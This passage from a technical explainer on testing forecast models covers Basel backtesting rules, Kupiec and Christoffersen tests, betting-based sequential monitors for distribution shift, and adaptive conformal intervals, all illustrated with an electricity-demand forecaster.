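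The exception count does not test whether the standardised approach measures that desk's risk any better. The Committee defends counting because it is simple and needs few assumptions, and in the earlier guidance it prefers an imperfect but clear framework to one that relies wholly on judgement. That is a good argument where the model's owner profits from a low forecast and will always have an explanation for the latest miss. It is weaker for the electricity company, which bears the cost of its own bad forecasts and could compare the model's errors with the errors from using last week's demand as the forecast.

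### Testing the number of misses and their timing

The Basel zones are tables for one case, 250 days at 99%. Paul Kupiec's *Techniques for Verifying the Accuracy of Risk Measurement Models* (1995) gives a test that works for any number of days and any permitted miss rate. It asks how much better the observed miss rate explains the record than the permitted one does. With x misses in n days, a permitted rate p and an observed rate q = x/n, the statistic is

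K = 2 × [x ln(q/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

For ten misses in 250 days, q is 0.04 and p is 0.01, so

K = 2 × [10 ln 4 + 240 ln(0.96/0.99)] = 2 × (13.86 − 7.39) ≈ 13.

If the model is correct and the record is long, K exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 13 is strong evidence against the model. Seven misses give 5.5, which is also over the cut-off, but six give only 3.6. A desk with 12 exceptions has a statistic of 19 and still keeps its model, so the desk limit is far more lenient than an ordinary statistical test.

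Kupiec's test also rejects models that miss too seldom. A year with no exceptions gives a statistic of 5.0, above the 3.84 cut-off, which suggests that the bank's figures are too cautious. The Basel rules have no penalty for this, since a supervisor has no reason to discourage caution. The electricity company might care, because intervals that are too wide lead it to keep too many power stations on standby. The cut-off is only approximate when so few misses are expected. According to the Committee's probabilities, a correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so Kupiec's test would reject it 9.5% of the time rather than the intended 5%.

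A record of misses is more informative when misses are more common. With 90% intervals, the company should expect 25 misses in 250 days, and Kupiec's test rejects the model at 35 or more. If the true miss rate rose to 16%, as in Stocker and colleagues' simulated shift, the model would pass only about 17% of the time. With 99% intervals, the test rejects at seven or more misses, and 37.5% of models whose miss rate has tripled would still pass. A company that wants to judge its model on misses should therefore count them on 90% intervals, even if it plans around 99% ones.

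All these probabilities assume that misses are independent, but misses in demand forecasts aren't. Thirty-five misses in 250 days means interval coverage of 86%, which is within the normal yearly range that Zhai and colleagues estimated for New England. Kupiec's test could therefore reject a sound model there because of one summer with many misses.

Peter Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) turns the timing of misses into a test of its own. If a model adapts properly to changing conditions, a miss today should not make a miss tomorrow any likelier. The test therefore compares the share of misses on days that follow a miss, a, with the share on days that follow a hit, b. Let c be the share of misses on all days that have a predecessor. The statistic is

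C = 2 × [log-likelihood of the record with a and b − log-likelihood with c alone],

where a log-likelihood is the sum, over all days, of the logarithm of the probability that the given rates assign to what happened. The cut-off is again 3.84.

Suppose a bank has five misses in 250 days, all on consecutive days in the middle of the year. Kupiec's statistic is 2.0, so the number of misses is acceptable. But four of the five days after a miss were also misses, compared with one of the 244 days after a hit, and Christoffersen's statistic is about 31. The two statistics add up to about 33, far above the cut-off of 5.99 for a joint test of the number and timing of misses. The model was probably too slow to raise its estimates when the market became more volatile.

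The test is seriously limited because it compares each day only with the day before. If the same five misses had fallen on alternate days over nine days, they would still be clustered, but Christoffersen's statistic would be only about 0.2, well below the cut-off. The test can also reject a correct model on little evidence. With four misses in a year, one pair on neighbouring days is enough to exceed the cut-off, and a correct model with four misses has such a pair about 5% of the time.

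Banks may run such tests alongside the required count, but the zones and the desk limits depend only on the count. Both tests are meant for a record of fixed length, so daily monitoring needs different methods.

### March 2020

Clustered misses became a practical problem for supervisors in March 2020, when the pandemic hit financial markets. Prices moved much further than models fitted to calmer months had predicted, and many banks had several exceptions within weeks. Under the rules then in force, the multiplier started at 3 and rose to 4 at ten exceptions, so this part of banks' capital requirements could rise by up to a third just as trading losses were reducing their capital.

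In 2020, supervisors softened the effect of the rule. On 30 March, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, allowed them to offset the higher multiplier by reducing a separate capital charge for risks that value-at-risk leaves out. The European Central Bank announced on 16 April that it would temporarily lower another part of the multiplier, which its supervisors set for each bank. In June, the EU amended its capital rules through Regulation 2020/873 to let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that didn't result from deficiencies in the bank's model.

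The argument for relief is that a trigger shared by every bank can make a crisis worse. Banks hold similar assets and fit their models to the same market history, so their models tend to miss on the same days. A common limit then raises all their capital requirements together. Banks that are short of capital may sell assets or refuse to buy what others are selling, which pushes prices down further and causes more exceptions. The UK regulator gave this as its reason for relief, saying that the automatic multiplier could make capital requirements excessively procyclical, meaning that they would rise in a downturn and make it worse. The desk rule could be harsher in such a crisis, because it would switch whole desks to another formula at once.

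As the earlier Basel Committee guidance points out, ten exceptions after a sudden change in the market may all have the same cause, which would make them weaker evidence of a bad model than ten separate incidents. The guidance suggests that the supervisor could respond by having the bank update its model quickly, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. Otherwise, it says, the increase in the red zone should be automatic. The current Basel Committee rules contain a similar exemption for desks. When accurate models at several banks fail together, supervisors may let the desks keep them if the banks adjust the models as soon as practicable.

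The weakness of this defence is that the forecasts were wrong. A bank needs capital most on the days when losses exceed its estimates, and its creditors are no safer because its competitors' models failed too. Under the EU's condition, supervisors must also decide whether an exception came from the market or from a deficiency in the model, and a model that adapts too slowly to volatility fits both descriptions. Relief for the whole industry is easier to justify as a way to prevent forced selling than as a judgement on the models. The electricity company doesn't have this problem, because switching to last week's demand as its forecast doesn't affect the weather.

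### Where the desk rule applies

The desk rule is part of the revised market-risk standards, which the Basel Committee wanted in force by January 2023. The Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025) reports that they were in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions, or about ten, at the end of September 2025. Canada and Japan are among them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). Switzerland is too, and it is home to UBS, one of the banks in Wood's *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (2026).

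As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply in the largest Western banking markets:

| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, Switzerland | Revised standards in force |
| European Union | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Start on 1 January 2028 for internal models |
| United States | New proposal in March 2026, without a start date |

UK banks will keep their existing model permissions during 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1 PRA publishes final rules* (2026). *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that neither Turkey nor India had any of the revised Basel rules in full effect in September 2025.

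Regulators have been more willing to relax the attribution test than the limits on exceptions. The European Commission has made the attribution test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, because desks were failing it for reasons that did not necessarily involve a faulty model, but it left the desk limits on exceptions in place. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026) proposes a similar three-year suspension for the UK, where desks would still have to pass backtesting. The EU may change the attribution test further. Regulators discussed more changes at a workshop in October, according to Wilkes (2026) in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*.

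Even where the desk rule is in force, few banks may be using models that it could withdraw. Wood reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standardised approach from the start. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that a "surprisingly small number of firms" in the UK planned to use models under the new rules. In the EU, the Commission's relief has done little to change banks' minds, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). The European Commission puts more of the blame on the extra capital that banks must hold for risks with too few observed prices to model than on the exception limits. A sound model would almost never reach those limits, so they are probably not the main reason. Many banks have moved to the fallback before any record of misses could force them to, and there is little experience so far of how the desk rule works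 in practice.

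## Alarms that can be checked after every forecast

The electricity company learns every evening whether demand fell inside that day's interval. If the model starts to fail in July, the company wants to find out before it has a 250-day record. Running Kupiec's test every evening on all the days so far, and switching to the fallback the first time the model fails the test, would push the false-alarm rate above 5%. That rate applies to a single test, and each repeat gives a sound model another chance to fail after an unlucky stretch. With normally distributed data, ten equally spaced tests on a growing record raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 19%, and a company that never stops testing is certain to get one eventually.

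Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated coin tosses to show that repeated checking causes more false alarms. They used a standard lower bound on the probability of heads, which should be too high only 10% of the time. When they checked it once, at a preset number of tosses, the error rate stayed within 10%. When they recomputed it as new tosses came in, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

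The company could compensate by making each look stricter. One scheme keeps the total chance of a false alarm within 5% by allowing the hundredth look a ten-thousandth of the first look's share, or about 0.0003%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive looks. Tonight's record is last night's plus one day. In the coin-toss simulations, a bound built from bets was tighter at every sample size.

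### A bet against the model

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use such bets to monitor a deployed model. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets before each outcome that the model will do worse than its limit. Write z for the loss on a forecast, which must lie between 0 and 1 (here 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit), ε for the limit and λ for the size of the bet. After t forecasts, the gambler's wealth is

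M_t = [1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)].

The gambler can choose each bet using only what is known before the outcome. The bet must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε, so that wealth stays above zero.

With a limit of 10% misses, a bet of λ multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.9λ after a miss and by 1 − 0.1λ after a hit. If the true miss rate has risen to 30%, the fixed bet that makes wealth grow fastest is 2.22. A miss then multiplies wealth by 3 and a hit by 0.78. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

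0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.78 ≈ 0.154

per forecast. To reach £20, it has to grow by ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 20 forecasts. A bad start can trigger the alarm much sooner, since three misses in the first three days would take wealth to £27.

If the miss rate is exactly 10%, the same bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. No choice of bets can change this, because each bet is placed before the outcome is known. By Ville's inequality (1939), if the model stays within its limit, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

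To see why, imagine 1,000 companies with sound models, each with a gambler who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £20. The gamblers start with £1,000 in total, and because no bet is favourable, their expected total never rises above that. If more than 50 of them reached £20 on average, those gamblers alone would hold more than £1,000 on average. So on average at most 5% ever reach £20, however long they play. The company can therefore check the monitor every evening for as long as it uses the model, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

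### Choosing the bet

The best bet depends on the new miss rate, which the company doesn't know. A bet of 2.22 suits a rise to 30%, but with that bet wealth tends to shrink unless the miss rate is above about 19%, so the alarm would usually fail to detect a rise to 16%, the rate in Stocker and colleagues' simulated shift. The best bet for that smaller rise is 0.67, and even then the alarm takes about 170 forecasts. Checking after every forecast therefore brings a quick alarm only when the model gets much worse.

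Timans and colleagues set the bet from the average m and the variance s² of past losses:

λ = (m − ε) ÷ [s² + (m − ε)²],

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2ε). This approximates the bet with the fastest growth, and for miss rates it is cautious. When the observed rate is 30%, it gives a bet of 0.8, with which the alarm takes about 29 forecasts instead of 20.

Another option is to split the starting £1 between several gamblers with different fixed bets and add up their wealth. Ville's inequality still applies to the total. With four gamblers, the total is always at least a quarter of what the best of them would have had with the full £1. For the rise to 30%, this delays the alarm by at most about nine forecasts.

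The company could use the size of its errors as the loss instead of misses, capping each error at 2,000 MW and dividing by 2,000, so that a limit of 300 MW becomes 0.15. Some cap is necessary because a single rare, very large error could otherwise account for most of the average loss, and no record of past errors could rule that out.

The guarantee covers one process at a time. If the company monitored ten regional models, each with an alarm at £20, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. Raising each alarm level to £200 brings that maximum back to 5% but delays each alarm by about 15 forecasts, again for a rise to 30%.

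### When a heatwave sets off the alarm

Ville's inequality has an advantage over Kupiec's test because it doesn't require misses to be independent. However, the probability of a miss, given everything that happened before, must be within the limit every day. The company's model breaks this condition because it misses on 30% of hot days. If monitoring began with a 20-day heatwave and six misses, wealth would reach £22 and set off the alarm.

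The alarm is technically correct, because the miss rate on those days was above the limit, but it is a poor reason to withdraw a model that will be fine again in September. The company knows the weather forecast before it places the bet, so it could use a higher limit for hot days or run a separate process for them. A limit slightly above 10% is also sensible on ordinary days, because one calibration set may leave the model with a true miss rate of 11%. Timans and colleagues prove that their monitor eventually detects any lasting excess, including one that small.

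### Restarted monitors

A good record also delays the alarm. Suppose the company places the fixed bet of 2.22 for 100 days on which the model misses 10% of the time. Ten misses and 90 hits leave the gambler with about £0.000009. If the miss rate then jumps to 30%, the gambler first has to recover those losses, so the alarm takes about 95 forecasts instead of 20. After a year at the 10% rate, it would take almost 300.

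The formula used by Timans and colleagues partly avoids this, because it sets the bet to zero while the average loss is within the limit, so wealth holds steady. But the average responds slowly. Fifty days after the jump, the miss rate over the whole record is still only 17%, so the bets are small. By a rough calculation, the delay is about 60 forecasts.

Restarting removes most of the problem. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new gambler with £1 every day and add up the wealth of all of them. The company only needs to store the total, which it updates by

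S_t = (S_{t−1} + 1) × [1 + λ(z_t − ε)].

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts form. CUSUM instead uses a single gambler and tops up their wealth to £1 whenever it falls below that. In both versions, a gambler has at least £1 to bet whenever the change comes.

Restarting requires a weaker guarantee about false alarms. With new money coming in every day, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the company controls the average time until it does. By the time of the alarm, the company has put in £1 for each forecast. If the model is sound, the bets are fair, so the expected total can't exceed the expected amount put in. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches £1,000, the expected number of forecasts before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000.

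| Monitor | Alarm level | Guarantee for a sound model | Delay from a fresh start | Delay after 100 quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started once | £20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 20 forecasts | 95 forecasts |
| Restarted daily | £1,000 | At least 1,000 forecasts on average before a false alarm | 45 forecasts | 45 forecasts or slightly fewer |

A run of 1,000 forecasts takes nearly three years if they are daily, but only six weeks if they are hourly. Even when false alarms average three years apart, one can come early. If they came at a constant rate of one per 1,000 days, the chance of one in the first year would be 31%. Even so, the restarted monitor suits a model that the company expects to use for years. A monitor started once is better for a trial of a few months, when there are few earlier good forecasts to delay its alarm. The company would have to choose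 the alarm level by weighing the harm from needless handovers against the harm from late ones.

Shin and colleagues monitored the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using an alarm level of 1,000. They looked for a rise in the average margin from below −1 to above 1 point, and assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points. The monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), monitors of this kind were apparently the first with a proven average time to a false alarm for many problems where the shape of the data's distribution is unknown.

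*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied both types of monitor to models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. A monitor started once, in January 2016, tested whether the link between the model's scores and actual repayments had fallen below a fixed limit. It raised no alarm in almost ten years, either for a model retrained every January or for one frozen in 2015. A restarted monitor tested for any change in the link and signalled a decline in the frozen model in April 2018. The results are compatible because the link can weaken and still be above the limit.

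The restarted monitor was guaranteed to run for at least 20 months on average before a false alarm. When Xu simulated an unchanging link over the same 116 months, the monitor raised an alarm in only 1.6% to 4.1% of runs, so false alarms can be much rarer than the guarantee suggests. In an earlier period, one of the monitor's alarms coincided with the model's first annual retraining, so an alarm can also reflect the company's own update to the model.

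### False alarms and delays in tests

Timans and colleagues compared their wealth process with the simplest rule, which raises an alarm as soon as the observed loss rate exceeds the limit. In the test closest to the electricity company's problem, a model estimated the wear of a ship's gas turbine and put an interval around each estimate. They had trained the model on a healthy turbine, so its intervals missed the true wear increasingly often as the turbine wore out. Another test monitored a classifier on satellite images from later years than those it was trained on, and a third monitored a detector of unfamiliar images as such images became more common.

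In each test, the limit on misses or errors and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10%. Timans and colleagues monitored many settings of each model at once, such as different interval widths, and repeated every test 50 times. The table gives the average delay, measured in forecasts, and the share of settings for which the simple rule raised false alarms in more than 10% of repetitions.

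| Test | Losses used | Simple rule: delay | Simple rule: settings with too many false alarms | Wealth process: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine wear | All | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Turbine wear | Last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |
| Satellite images | All | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Satellite images | Last 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 |
| Unfamiliar images | All | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Unfamiliar images | Last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |

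The wealth process raised no false alarms for any setting in these tests. With a permitted rate of 10%, this suggests that the alarm level was higher than necessary, which delays alarms. The simple rule is a weak alternative because it makes no allowance for chance. On the turbine, though, it had no false alarms for any setting when it used the last 200 losses, and its delay was 293 forecasts, compared with 419 for the wealth process. A rule without a guarantee can do better on a particular dataset, but the company would have to know in advance which window to choose.

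Using only recent losses cut the wealth process's delay on the turbine by more than two-thirds, because the long healthy period no longer counted. But if the product itself drops its oldest terms, Ville's inequality no longer covers the model's whole deployment. The restarted guarantee still holds, but at an alarm level of 10 it ensures an average of only ten forecasts before a false alarm. The absence of false alarms in the windowed tests is therefore more an experimental result than a consequence of the theory.

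The delays also varied widely. On the turbine, with a window of 50, the mean delay was 394 forecasts and the standard deviation was 514. For a company that makes one forecast a day, that mean is more than a year. Most of these shifts were gradual, and an abrupt one was much easier to detect. When nearly every image suddenly became unfamiliar, the alarm took about 90 forecasts, and most of that delay probably fell within a 100-forecast warm-up period during which the monitor could not raise an alarm.

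### Ignoring changes that do no harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas's older method tracks a different quantity, the average risk since deployment. The company uses past cases to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal miss rate, say 11%, and adds a tolerance of 5 points. After every forecast, it calculates a lower bound on the average miss rate so far, using a formula that stays valid under continuous checking. The alarm goes off when the lower bound passes 16%. If the company allows each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the lifetime chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

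The alarm has a tolerance because many distribution shifts do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier to give sets of possible labels that missed the right one at most 10% of the time, then added artificial fog to the images. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the miss rate enough to trigger an alarm. How different the inputs look is a poor guide to whether the forecasts have become worse. In a test on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image did the most damage, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion.

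Tracking the average since deployment makes the monitor less sensitive to a single heatwave, but it can be very slow. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% after 100 quiet days, the true average takes another 43 days to pass 16%. After 1,000 quiet days, it takes 429. No statistical method could raise a justified alarm before then, because the average is still within its limit, and the bounds add a further delay. In tests by Timans and colleagues with a window of 50, a wealth process closely related to this method took 1.4 to 2.7 times as long as their own method.

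*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on how each error ranks among past errors. An error of 600 MW would be the second largest if added to the company's nineteen calibration errors, which gives it a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The exact value is drawn at random from that range, so that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as nothing changes. A gambler who expects large errors can multiply their wealth by 1.5 − p, which is at least 1.40 for this error but only 0.60 to 0.65 for an error of 50 MW. The gambler's wealth over time is called a conformal martingale.

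The basic form of this alarm reacts to any change in the errors, even a harmless one. WATCH deals with this by weighting the past errors. If this summer has more hot days than the calibration set, errors from past hot days count for more, so a large error on a hot day is no longer unusual. A second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, determines when the weighting starts. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs are probably too different from past data for weighting to help. If only the main monitor does, the relationship between weather and demand has probably changed.

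On US data about medical spending, Prinster and colleagues simulated a shift towards cases that were easier to predict. The basic martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted version narrowed its intervals, kept to its 90% target and raised none. They also measured how soon the monitors detected harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The monitors that started once had a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm, and the restarted ones an average of at least 20,000 forecasts before one. These are the average delays in forecasts:

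| Dataset | WATCH, started once | Average-risk method, started once | WATCH, restarted | Average-risk method, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Prinster and colleagues emphasise that WATCH was more than three times as fast as the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. That is true of the versions that start once, but restarting removes most of the gap, and all of it on the bike-sharing data. However, the restarted average-risk method needs far more computing time as the record grows. The monitors also test for different things. WATCH can raise an alarm when errors grow, even if the miss rate is still acceptable.

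Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication because the original proof had left out a necessary condition, which is that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The correction doesn't affect their experiments. But daily electricity demand breaks this condition because it depends much more on yesterday's demand than on demand on a day last month. The electricity company could still use WATCH and test its false-alarm rate on old data, but it couldn't rely on the guarantee.

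### When few outcomes are available

All these monitors need outcomes. The company gets one every evening, but it has to wait four days to check a forecast made four days ahead. In other applications, true outcomes are expensive to obtain, so the operator checks only a sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to such cases by using a second model to predict the missing outcomes.

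The guesses may be biased, so the method corrects them using the cases where the truth is known. Suppose the guesses imply that the model is wrong in 20% of the unchecked cases. In the checked cases, they imply an error rate of 12%, but the true rate is 14%. The method therefore adds 2 points to the estimate for the unchecked cases, making it 22%. With this correction, a poor second model makes the estimate less precise but not biased, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

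In their tests, each time step had one checked case and fifteen unchecked ones, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%. On images with increasing noise, the average risk passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for the method that used only the checked cases. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the other method. These are modest gains, shortening the delay by 12% to 20%. Better guesses made the alarm somewhat earlier, at step 450 on average with the strongest guessing model compared with 509 with the weakest.

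In the image test, a method that relied entirely on guesses raised no alarm, so checking even one case in sixteen helped a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on classification, and how much it would help with forecasts of a continuous quantity is an open question.

### Abstaining after an alarm

After an alarm, the company could abstain on individual forecasts more often instead of handing over fully to the fallback. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) presents a similar system built for classifiers that label messages to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. A monitor compares the classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. When the monitor raises an alarm, a second layer gives each message a conformal set of possible labels, meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. The system abstains if the set contains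 both labels or neither.

The second layer weights past cases to resemble the new ones, much as WATCH does. Leong tested it separately from the alarm, on four classifiers. For harmful messages that another model had reworded, the sets contained the right label this often:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift, unweighted | After the shift, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
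| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The weighting did almost nothing for three of the four. To calculate the weights, the system learns to tell old messages from new ones, using between 768 and 4,096 numbers to describe each message. With that many numbers and only a few hundred messages, it separated the two groups perfectly. Every old message then looked equally unlike the new ones and got the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect, and nothing showed that it had failed. Reducing the description to 32 numbers largely solved this for one other shift, in which the new messages were known attempts to trick chatbots. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

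Even the successful cases are hard to judge, because a set with both labels always includes the correct one and Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. On the attempts at tricking chatbots, DeBERTa's weighted sets reached 98.5% coverage, higher than before the shift, which may reflect a lot of abstention. All the calibration messages were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the correct label changed completely along with the wording. Weighting by inputs isn't designed to handle that change in labels.

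The electricity company describes each day with a few weather variables, so its weights are less likely to collapse in this way. The weights would help in a summer with more hot days than usual, since the company has old errors from hot days, but not with the new factories, since all the old errors predate them.

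## Widening the intervals instead of withdrawing the model

After the factories open, the company could keep using the model and widen its intervals until they again contain nine outcomes in ten. A handover needs an alarm level, a fallback and a condition for return, and a false alarm takes a sound model out of use. If the company instead widens the intervals after an unlucky week, it holds some extra reserve capacity for a few days, and the intervals narrow again once outcomes fall inside them. Widening also starts after the first miss, whereas even a well-chosen bet against the model took about 170 forecasts to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 16%. The people who schedule the power stations still get a forecast every morning, and the width of its interval suggests how far to trust it.

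### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed the best-known method of this kind, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), in 2021. Split conformal prediction uses a fixed miss rate α to choose which past error sets the margin. ACI replaces α with a level α_t that moves after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10%, a miss lowers the level by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ. A lower level selects a larger past error, which makes the next interval wider. One miss offsets nine hits, so the level holds steady only if one forecast in ten misses.

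The table follows the company through the first ten days after the factories open. It uses the company's nineteen calibration errors, but the outcomes are invented. The step size of 0.04 is large, but smaller steps would produce little movement in ten days.

| Day | Level | Margin | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 520 MW | 610 MW | Miss |
| 2 | 0.064 | 710 MW | 480 MW | Hit |
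| 3 | 0.068 | 710 MW | 790 MW | Miss |
| 4 | 0.032 | Infinite | 350 MW | Hit |
| 5 | 0.036 | Infinite | 560 MW | Hit |
| 6 | 0.040 | Infinite | 850 MW | Hit |
| 7 | 0.044 | Infinite | 420 MW | Hit |
| 8 | 0.048 | Infinite | 300 MW | Hit |
| 9 | 0.052 | 710 MW | 640 MW | Hit |
| 10 | 0.056 | 710 MW | 510 MW | Hit |

To set the margin, rank the 19 past errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 20 × (1 − level), with the position rounded up to a whole number. On day 2 the position is 18.72, which rounds up to 19, so the margin is the largest past error. On day 4 it is 19.36, which rounds up to 20. There are only 19 errors, so the interval is infinite. An infinite interval can't miss, so the level rises by 0.004 a day until the intervals become finite again on day 9.

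A fixed margin of 520 MW would have missed five of these outcomes, while ACI missed only two. But half of ACI's intervals were infinite, and bad luck explains only part of that. With the factories running, about 16% of outcomes fall outside even the 710 MW margin, the largest finite margin available from the nineteen errors. To bring the average miss rate down to 10%, ACI has to issue infinite intervals on more than a third of days.

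The company can avoid this by continually replacing its oldest calibration errors with new ones, which include the effect of the factories. It can also apply the steps to the margin itself. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes this version of ACI. With a step of 100 MW, each miss adds 90 MW to the margin and each hit subtracts 10 MW. The margin would then settle at around 800 MW, wide enough to contain nine outcomes in ten.

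The forecasts would still be 400 MW too low on average. A margin of 800 MW makes the interval 1,600 MW wide. If the company instead added 400 MW to every forecast, it could go back to a margin of 520 MW and a width of 1,040 MW.

### The long-run bound

ACI's guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. Adding up the updates over the first τ forecasts gives

α_{τ+1} = α + γ(ατ − S_τ),

where S_τ is the number of misses so far. The level always stays above −γ, because once it is at zero or below, the interval is infinite and the next result must be a hit. Rearranging gives the form of the bound that Fang uses:

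S_τ/τ ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γτ).

With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, the last term is 11/τ. However long the company uses the method, it can never have more than 11 misses beyond its allowance of one in ten. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 21% after 100 forecasts, but no higher than 11.1% after 1,000. The original 2021 bound also limits how far the miss rate can fall below the target, but it is much looser. With the same settings, it allows a gap of 91 percentage points after 100 forecasts, so any miss rate would satisfy it.

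A larger step tightens the bound. With a step of 0.04, the excess is at most 3.5 misses, but the intervals change abruptly, as in the table. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, point out that tests on old data can't settle which step size to use if the future may be quite different. One answer is to run several step sizes side by side and give more weight to those that have done well recently. Liu and colleagues avoid the step size by setting the margin through bets on hits and misses. They report a better balance between width and coverage than earlier methods.

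Stocker and colleagues compared several methods on the simulated jump that reduced split conformal coverage to about 84%. They kept the forecaster fixed, so only the intervals could adjust to the change. Coverage stayed near 90% with ACI at step sizes of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, with two schemes that gave more weight to recent calibration errors, and with EnbPI, which combines 25 models and keeps replacing old errors with new ones. Coverage fell to 81% with a scheme that used only the last 50 calibration errors.

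Some of these results are hard to explain. With a step size of 0.001 and 16% misses, ACI's level would fall only from 10% to about 8% over the 300 test forecasts, which is too little to restore 90% coverage. According to the experiment's description, the two successful weighting schemes used only errors from before the jump, which could not reflect it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for ranking the adaptive methods.

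### Guarantees that hold under any shift

ACI limits the share of misses in the record. The company might prefer a guarantee that tomorrow's interval has at most a 10% chance of missing, but Fang's impossibility proof rules this out for bounded intervals.

Two scenarios can share the same history and the same weather forecast for tomorrow, yet demand follows its usual pattern in the first, while in the second something changes overnight and demand lands far outside the usual range. The company has the same data in both, so it issues the same interval, say 14,480 to 15,520 MW, and almost certainly misses in the second. Any wider finite interval could also miss, because the change could be larger still. This is a worst case, since the grid's capacity limits how much electricity people can use.

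An average can stay within its target despite a single disaster, so Fang aims to keep the average probability of a miss within the target at all times. Each forecast adds the target miss rate, α, to an allowance, and the company may issue a bounded interval only if the allowance would cover a guaranteed miss that day. With a 10% target, the allowance doesn't reach one full miss until the tenth forecast, so the first nine intervals have to be infinite, apart from a small permitted chance of failure.

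The budget has to cover the true miss probabilities, but the company sees only hits and misses, and an interval with a 30% chance of missing will usually hit. Fang therefore adds an allowance for luck to the observed misses, using bounds that remain valid under continuous checking, and puts the larger total into ACI's update. As a result, with a 10% target and 95% confidence, the version that gave the narrowest intervals in Fang's simulations would issue only infinite intervals for about the first 155 forecasts, or about five months of daily forecasts.

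Each of the 500 simulation runs had 10,000 forecasts and a 5% target. The process changed after 4,000 forecasts and again after 7,000, when the noise tripled. The miss rate in the table is the median, across runs, of the highest value the true average reached. The last two columns give figures for the three phases in order.

| Method | Average taken over | Highest average miss rate | Infinite intervals | Median width of finite intervals |
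|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | All forecasts | 7.9% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3.9, 5.6, 13.2 |
| ACI | All forecasts | 5.9% | 0%, 2%, 2% | 3.9, 6.0, 14.8 |
| Fang | All forecasts | 3.9% | 16%, 3%, 3% | 4.2, 6.2, 15.1 |
| Fang | Latest half | 2.5% | 46%, 9%, 7% | 4.9, 6.9, 16.6 |
| Fang | Last 500 | 0.1% | 96%, 96%, 96% | 5.2, 7.3, 18.7 |

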